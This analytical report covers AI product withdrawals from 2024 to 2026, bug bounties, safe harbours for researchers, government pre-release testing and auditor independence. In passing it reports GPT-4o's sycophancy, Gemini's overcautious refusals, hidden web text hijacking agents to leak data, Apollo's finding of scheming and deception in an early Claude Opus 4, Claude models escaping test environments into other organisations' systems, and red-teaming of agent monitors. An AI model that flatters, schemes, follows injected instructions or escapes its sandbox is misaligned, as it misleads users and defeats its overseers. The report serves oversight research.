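Companies made the first five decisions in the table themselves. The US government forced the sixth.

| Product and date | What prompted the withdrawal | Time to action | What went off, and for how long | Earlier written commitment cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini, February 2024 | Inaccurate and offensive images that spread online | Days after the images spread, three weeks after launch | All images of people; about six months | None |
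| OpenAI GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattering answers, noticed by users and staff | Two days after the rollout ended | The update; OpenAI went back to an earlier version | The company's Model Spec, in explaining the fault |
| xAI Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real women and children | Weeks | Some editing and generation of images of real people; no end date | No AI safety pledge |
| Meta Muse Image, July 2026 | Complaints about privacy and consent | Three days after launch | One way of using other people's Instagram pictures; no plan to restore it | None |
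| Google Earth, July 2026 | Fears of fake satellite images | One day after launch | The image generator; no return date given | Google's rules for users |
| Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A Commerce Department order | Hours after the order | Both models, for everyone; 19 days until general access returned | None; the order was binding |

Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, including the many that would have been fine, but left the rest of the product running. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return only one ethnicity. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become so cautious that it refused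 some harmless requests. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the faulty images went viral the same week Google acted. Google began restoring the feature in late August, starting with paying customers.

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of a withdrawal, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults in a product with some 500 million weekly users.

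Some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no launch test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Managers released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". One likely cause of the flattery was that OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. People may well enjoy being flattered, so the trial users' approval was weak evidence that the update was safe.

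OpenAI acknowledged that its Model Spec, a written public commitment on how its models should behave, discourages flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, had made the same point to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. But the Model Spec sets a standard for the model's conduct and doesn't require the company to withdraw a model that falls short. It was useful in giving critics a definite standard to hold OpenAI to, though OpenAI cited user feedback and internal monitoring when it explained the decision.

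xAI was much slower, and the harm was worse. People had been using Grok, its chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs posted on the social network X. The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations* describes weeks of backlash before the main restrictions arrived on 14 January 2026. A narrower limit had come a week earlier, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). By the time of the January announcement, California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun inquiries of their own. Three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recounts.

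X's safety team said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reported that this restriction also applied to paying subscribers. The company blocked users from generating new images of this kind only in places where such images are illegal, which strongly suggests that the law influenced its decision. The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted that, according to multiple reports, the editing restriction was not yet working.

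Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator, on 7 July 2026. One feature let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and use that person's likeness in a new picture, unless the account holder had opted out. *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026) describes a flurry of posts explaining how to opt out, and the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. Meta kept the rest of Muse Image running but withdrew this feature, saying in a 10 July update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark".

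Google acted even faster at the end of that month, when it removed an AI satellite image generator from Google Earth a day after adding it. Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) quotes Google as saying that people were sharing screenshots which appeared to break its policies. Researchers who use satellite images to check claims about wars and disasters feared that the tool would make real images easier to doubt. According to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), Google pointed out that it had watermarked the generated images and kept them out of the main view of Google Earth. Watermarking was the kind of precaution Google had promised the White House in 2023, but the company still concluded that the product needed stronger safeguards.

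### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping hackers, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both versions. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported by shortly after midnight that both were off.

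Anthropic had to work out how to exclude the users the government had chosen. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI could confine its block to Italy, because a service can estimate a user's location far more easily than their nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note for clients, advises developers to consider whether they now need controls for checking nationality.

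The government's letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company knew of no harmful result from any reported way around its safeguards. Anthropic later explained that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer publishes its models' weights. If those tests were sound, the order removed an ability that people could easily get elsewhere, including from copies of Kimi that no government could recall.

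Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, and officials may have known things they did not disclose. An order can also protect people when a company is too confident in its own safeguards. But without published reasons, outsiders could not easily judge whether the danger justified cutting off a model that, by Anthropic's account, served hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

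Restoring the models took far longer than switching them off. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary programming. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June after evaluating what it called "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

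### Whether a pledge made the difference

None of the companies gave a shared pledge as its reason for withdrawing a product. This is weaker evidence against pledges than it may seem, because a company could not reasonably cite a duty it had never accepted. The pledges may also have helped indirectly, for example by encouraging companies to monitor their products, and companies would probably not mention that in a press statement.

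Publicity explains the withdrawals better. Complaints came before all five voluntary withdrawals, and in Meta's case they came from the people whose pictures the product used. OpenAI's own monitoring also played a part. Legal pressure is most visible with Grok, but the investigations and the bad press came at the same time, and nobody outside xAI can say which mattered more.

The companies did not respond faster when the harm was more serious. Google and Meta removed minor features within days, while xAI took weeks to restrict a tool that people were using to sexualise children. Cost may explain part of the difference, because Google and Meta's features were new and could be removed without closing the larger product. None of the five cases shows what a company would do if the dangerous product were also its main source of income.

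These are also cases that journalists noticed. A company that quietly fixes a fault before anyone complains leaves little public record, and so does one that ignores a harm nobody reports. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. One category covers features that companies disabled or withdrew. Even a collection this large can miss unreported cases, because it depends on media reports. The researchers also caution that an announced response may not have happened, or may not have worked.

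In several cases, companies made promises after withdrawing a product. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems such as flattery or deception, even when its usual measurements looked good. On the day the government lifted its order, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

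## Security testing by outside researchers and governments

People outside the company complained before each of the voluntary withdrawals described above, but the public already had the product by then. Outside testing, which the companies promised the White House in 2023, is meant to find faults earlier. How much outside testers can find depends on rules about access and publication, most of which are written by the company being tested.

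### Four routes for outside testers

A company can invite specialists to red-team a model before release. It chooses the testers, who usually sign a confidentiality agreement, and gives them an unfinished version. The public then reads the company's summary of the testers' findings. A bug bounty is open to more people, and the company pays them for the flaws they find.

Researchers can also test a product without the company's invitation, using the same version as any customer. If they find a flaw, they customarily tell the company privately and give it some time to fix the flaw before publishing, a practice known as responsible or coordinated disclosure. Government institutes test under agreements with the companies and can use secret knowledge about weapons or hacking that private testers lack.

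| Route | Who sets the scope | Access | Who may publish | Who fixes the flaw, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited red-teaming | The company | Often an unreleased model | Usually the company | The company, with no outside deadline |
| Bug bounty | The company | The product on sale, or a test version | The tester, if the company consents | The company, usually with no fixed deadline |
| Uninvited research | The researcher, within the law and the terms of use | Whatever a customer gets | The researcher, who by custom waits | The company; the researcher can set a date for publication |
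| Government institute | The institute and the company together | Unreleased models, sometimes with weaker safeguards | Whoever the agreement allows | The company; the British and US institutes cannot order a repair |

An uninvited researcher can put pressure on a company mainly by setting a publication date. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's own disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. According to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The new windows start in January 2027. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* notes that they apply to flaws Anthropic reports to other organisations, not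 to flaws outsiders report to Anthropic.

The disclosure rules that Anthropic used until 7 May 2026 set no deadline after which outside researchers could publish the flaws they reported. Anthropic (2026) promised to acknowledge a report within three business days and then to act "promptly". It asked researchers to tell nobody else about a flaw until it gave them written notice. The company said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to agree on the timing, but a slow repair could still have postponed publication indefinitely. Some faults in AI models do take longer to fix than ordinary software bugs, because the developer may have to retrain something, but that would justify a longer deadline and hardly the lack of one.

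### What a bounty pays for

AI companies were slow to offer bounties for flaws peculiar to AI. The best known is the jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that many developers' programmes specifically excluded jailbreaks, and that people broadly recognised that every model then in use could be jailbroken to some extent. A company that promised to pay for every jailbreak might have received an unlimited number of reports.

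As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays only for the most dangerous kind of jailbreak, a "universal" one, which is a single technique that works across a wide range of requests. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to a test version with the same model and classifiers as the company's most advanced product. Anthropic also gives them a set of harmful questions about biology. To earn the reward, they must find a new technique that draws detailed, accurate answers to those questions. The company grades the answers with an internal scoring guide and pays up to $35,000, at its sole discretion.

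The programme does not pay for a trick that works on only one question. A separate public bounty covers ordinary security flaws in Anthropic's websites and servers, but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model. A researcher who discovered that Claude reliably gives dangerous advice to suicidal people could email the company, but would have no clear claim to payment under either programme.

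Participants in the biology programme may say that it exists and that they take part. They need Anthropic's consent to describe a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, and one that Anthropic has fixed might still work on another company's model. But secrecy also keeps the public from learning from the testers how often the safeguards fail.

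OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that covers, among other things, attacks on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. In a typical case, hidden text on a web page hijacks the agent and makes it leak the user's private data. The program excludes general jailbreaks. SecurityWeek put the top payment at $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggestions for fixing them.

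A hijacking attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. This saves the company from investigating flukes, but it is a strange threshold for safety. If an attack works 30 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times has a 1 − 0.7³ chance of at least one success, or about 66 per cent. An attacker who plants the attack text on a busy website gets far more than three attempts.

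For biology, OpenAI runs a private programme whose participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its forerunner, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), asked for one prompt that would defeat all ten of its safety questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's top reward was $15,000 in 2024 and has also risen since. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for breaking a set of classifiers before their release, so that the company had a chance to fix them first. Higher rewards may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or just that the companies now fear them more.

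### Protection for researchers whom nobody invited

A researcher who tests a chatbot's safeguards without an invitation usually has to break its terms of use, which forbid attempts to get around those safeguards. The company could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to do either if the researcher acts in good faith and follows reasonable rules.

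*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney. It found that rules meant to deter misuse also deterred safety research, because researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Midjourney, for example, had suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted film stills. Some companies ran access programmes for researchers but chose who got in, which let them favour friendly researchers.

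The researchers proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed established rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account. Criminals who are caught could falsely claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a proper appeal to anyone they suspended. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposals.

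Protecting researchers from account closures matters at least as much as protecting them from lawsuits. AI companies have rarely taken safety researchers to court, but they can close an account in seconds, and that can end a project. Changing the law would not necessarily prevent such closures. When researchers asked for an exemption from US copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, partly because many of the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' terms and account controls.

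A second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025), addressed what should happen after someone finds a flaw. Researchers often had nowhere suitable to report it, and a jailbreak that works on one company's model frequently works on others. The paper proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that offer safe harbours and cover far more than security bugs, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every affected company. At present researchers have to notify those companies themselves. Anthropic, for instance, asks in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services write to each company separately.

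Companies have adopted only parts of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI went furthest early on, extending its legal safe harbour to research on model safety after it saw a draft. Under its rules of early 2026, Anthropic promised not to sue over good-faith security research, but red-teaming of its models was out of scope. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for Anthropic and many other companies, now has a separate safe harbour for AI research that its clients can choose to adopt. In May 2026, the listing for Anthropic's older programme showed HackerOne's standard safe harbour for security research, but the entry for the AI safe harbour was blank.

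The existing promises to protect researchers let the company decide who has acted in good faith, a weakness that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over that decision, and it kept those words when it moved to its new public bounty in May 2026. A researcher therefore cannot be sure of protection until the company has seen the findings.

### The Cathedral dispute

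This discretion became important in October 2026, when the startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had reached some of Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency had founded it only months earlier. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, and that the software involved came from other vendors.

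According to Cathedral's draft report, its agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that these systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. Anthropic said that Cathedral never reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

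The two lists are compatible, because Cathedral could have read salaries and staff messages without coming near the weights. The companies disagree less about what happened than about how much it matters. Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for American companies, arguing that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had found no sign that anyone else had got in the same way.

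Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to present the episode as they did. Cathedral sells protection against such intrusions, had raised $160 million from investors and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic was about to list its shares. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, to read the draft. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He described the risk from connected outside software as difficult and very common, but said Anthropic could have managed it better.

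Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. Neither press account identifies the rule Cathedral allegedly broke.

The dispute may concern limits like those in the rules Anthropic used until May. The first rule excluded any system that a third party owned or ran, even one under an Anthropic web address. The second required researchers to go no further than they needed to prove that a flaw existed, and to avoid reading messages except by accident. If similar rules applied in October, Cathedral would have had trouble with the first, given whose software was involved. The second is harder to judge. Salaries, transcripts and staff messages seem like more than a tester would need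 to prove one flaw, but if each came from a different system, the tester might have needed a glimpse of each. Settling this would require a neutral person to read the access logs, but under the bounty's terms, the person who decides works for Anthropic.

A company has good reasons to exclude other companies' systems from its bounty. Anthropic cannot authorise testing of its suppliers' systems, and a supplier could sue a researcher even if Anthropic had chosen not to. The software-hosting company GitHub states this limit in its own safe harbour. It also promises to get an affected third party's written commitment not to take legal action before sharing even anonymous details of a report with them.

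But spies and criminals ignore a bounty program's limits on what may be attacked. According to Anthropic's spokesperson, Cathedral first spent several days attacking the company's own software and failed. A researcher who followed the older rules would have stopped there, and Anthropic could have taken the result as good news. The company could reduce this gap by writing permission for such tests into its contracts with suppliers. It would also be more convincing about who broke the rules if an independent referee had decided the question.

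### Early access for governments

A government institute has more leverage than a startup, because a company has more to lose by annoying it. The first large promise of access came on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in England, when he announced that a group of governments and leading AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The agreement was not legally binding and set no terms for how early or in what form a company had to hand over a model.

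Within six months there was evidence that testing before release was not working well. Politico reported in April 2024, in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute access to their newest models before release, while Google DeepMind had allowed some early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Obstacles included protecting a secret model on another organisation's computers, and the institute was only a few months old. But the companies had publicly agreed to the idea before working out whether they could do it.

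Access improved once the companies signed separate agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would each give it access to major new models before and after public release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both continued to test models. The agreements were still voluntary, but each specified two parties and a task, which made them easier to carry out than a summit declaration.

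President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a broader "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Read literally, "up to" sets a maximum, so two days' access would also fit. The order states that it does not create a licence requirement.

Events that month made it harder to regard the commitments as voluntary. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. After seeing the government force a rival to withdraw a product, a company will probably be more reluctant to refuse early access.

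The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check how long the testers get with each model, what they look for or what happens after a bad result. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a published list of tests for weapons knowledge would help companies train their models for those tests. It is much harder to see why the length of testing or the names of the models tested should be secret.

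### What outside tests changed

In the clearest cases, companies changed a model or its safeguards after outside testers found a problem. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the report released with the model, and said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released.

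Government testers have also found faults that the companies missed. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had combined two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking attack. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI's engineers had thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The same month, Anthropic said that government testers had discovered a type of universal jailbreak, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response instead of patching the single fault. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to publicise warnings they ignored, but each describes a specific fault and how it was fixed.

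Launches that a company postponed because of a tester's finding are much harder to find. When the US institute tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published this in November, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. The finding was perhaps unsurprising, since other companies' models had the same weakness, and the model may not have been dangerous enough for it to matter much. But the example shows that early access does not give the tester a say over the release. A government did affect the release of GPT-5.6, though it is not publicly known whether a test result prompted the request.

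Testers also need enough time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to the report, testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with the newer o3 model. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and care. Automation helps with known dangers, which a company can turn into a fixed set of questions, more than with abilities that nobody has thought to look for. METR, an outside group that tested o3, cautioned that it had done so in a relatively short time and that the model might be capable of more than its results showed.

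Sometimes testers received a model too late to affect its launch. In August 2025, Time reported that Google had given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it that March. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but the company said it had kept them. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which allows both readings.

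## Auditors hired by the company they audit

A tester finds and reports faults in a product, while an auditor checks whether the company's own arrangements for noticing and fixing faults work. If an AI agent escaped a test environment and broke into a stranger's server, a tester would try to learn how it did so and whether it would do it again. An auditor would ask why no alarm went off, who was supposed to read the logs that night, and whether that person had the authority to stop the test, because repairing the agent would not fix problems in how the company monitors its tests.

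Several large developers disclosed incidents of this general kind in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. One of OpenAI's involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to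 do this kind of work, but the incidents support it.

Outsiders have already tested the monitoring systems of two AI companies. METR lists an exercise from October 2026 in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March. Both exercises mainly tested the company's monitoring rather than the model itself.

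### The White House accord and its deadlines

The 2026 White House accord went further than earlier shared pledges by promising an outside check on the company's controls as well as tests of its models. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. A White House statement in December named Musk's company as SpaceX. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

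1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls must cover hacking and biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not break into technical systems in ways nobody intended.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
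3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and from the auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies have long organised their risk management in a similar way, but a bank also has a regulator that can fine it or take away its licence. The accord carries no penalties. Trump told reporters it was morally binding, according to Mascellino. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

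On 3 December the White House published the five deadlines its AI task force had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as follows.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | To hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
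| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but, as Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on 30 December, then wait two years for a report. None of the five deadlines covers publication either, so the report could go only to the board committee.

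The order of the dates is also slightly odd. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards, which it writes itself. An auditor who starts in December may therefore have little to audit against until February. If the board committee meets on time, it will probably review compliance without an audit report. These may just be early problems in a new system, and a rough timetable is more useful to outsiders than none.

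The promise to hire an auditor may require very little of two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both announced arrangements with outside evaluators before the deadlines existed and presented them as fulfilling the accord. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether its models follow their developers' intentions and on safeguards during training and internal use, while the accord's controls also cover biology, chemistry and hacking. Nobody has said how much of this an auditor must examine for a company to fulfil the promise.

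### What makes an auditor independent

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a loophole in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She objects that the accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, and stricter rules on who may do them would probably bring it business. But she is right that the accord lacks these definitions, and the December deadlines did not add them.

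An auditor's independence depends on several practical arrangements, and a company can get some of them right and others wrong:

- **Who chooses the auditor.** An auditor who hopes to be back next year has a reason to be agreeable this year.
- **Who pays.** If one client provides much of an auditor's income, a harsh report could cost the auditor a great deal.
- **Who sets the scope.** An auditor can report honestly on the controls the company selected while the real danger lies elsewhere. Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement.
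- **What the auditor may see.** Staff can describe a control that exists only on paper. To find out, the auditor needs the logs, the models and private conversations with the people who do the work.
- **Who can cut or delay the report.** A company that cannot change a conclusion may still be able to remove the evidence for it, or hold it back until after a launch.

Before the autumn of 2026, the companies had promised almost nothing about not interfering with what outside assessors reported. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety frameworks in 2025 and found that none contained such a promise.

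Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. When it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in September, it wrote that there were as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, with access closer to an employee's than a visitor's.

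The Accenture partnership is a hard case. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how Accenture's specialist AI business will test models and safeguards, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business. But it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and because both companies plan to invest so much in the venture, both have an interest in its looking successful.

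METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, avoids the problem of fees by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have provided access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk displeasing a company. Gyges (2026) still doubts that METR is independent, and argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants usually could not audit people they had lived with or dated.

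METR's record is a partial answer. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and concluded that the report did "not adequately support its conclusion". It criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. This was a fairly tough review from friends of the company. It does not show what they would do if the stakes were much higher, and it does not address Gyges's point about authority, since METR can publish a criticism but cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

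Commercial auditors have licences, professional rules on conflicts of interest and outside reviews of their work, but they depend on their clients' fees. The nonprofits that understand frontier models best come from a small field in which many people know each other, though at least one of them, METR, takes no fees from the companies. Desai suggests combining the two kinds of expertise, but does not suggest taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

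### Anthropic's arrangement and OpenAI's

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the two companies' terms. OpenAI's terms vary by assessor, so some entries apply to only one assessor.

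| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce and METR take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Size and length | Six people, with ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: a six-week pilot |
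| Who sets the scope | METR controls its methods and conclusions; Anthropic can decline requests for access | Agreed project by project; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What they may see | Close to what an employee sees | Selected models, records and staff; Transluce says this is not "employee-like" |
| Who publishes | METR, without a veto | The assessors, with limits on some subjects |
| Cuts and delays | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
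| What they may reveal about the cuts | That Anthropic made them, and whether they affected the conclusions | Apollo and Transluce can explain how they affected the conclusions |

On paper, METR has the better terms at Anthropic, mainly because it has more access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team uses the company's internal tools. Boero's (2026) article for the French technology site Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, put the lack of a veto in its headline. But Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

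Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows OpenAI's restrictions most clearly, because it sets out the agreement in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and many transcripts of earlier tests. But the agreement forbids them to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Apollo had argued in September that some of the worst dangers may arise inside a company long before it releases a model.

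A separate rule bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Companies have a fair reason for this requirement, since an employee may be mistaken or may be describing someone else's project. But auditors talk to employees to find out where practice differs from the written rules, and the requirement lets the company see what they learn before the public does.

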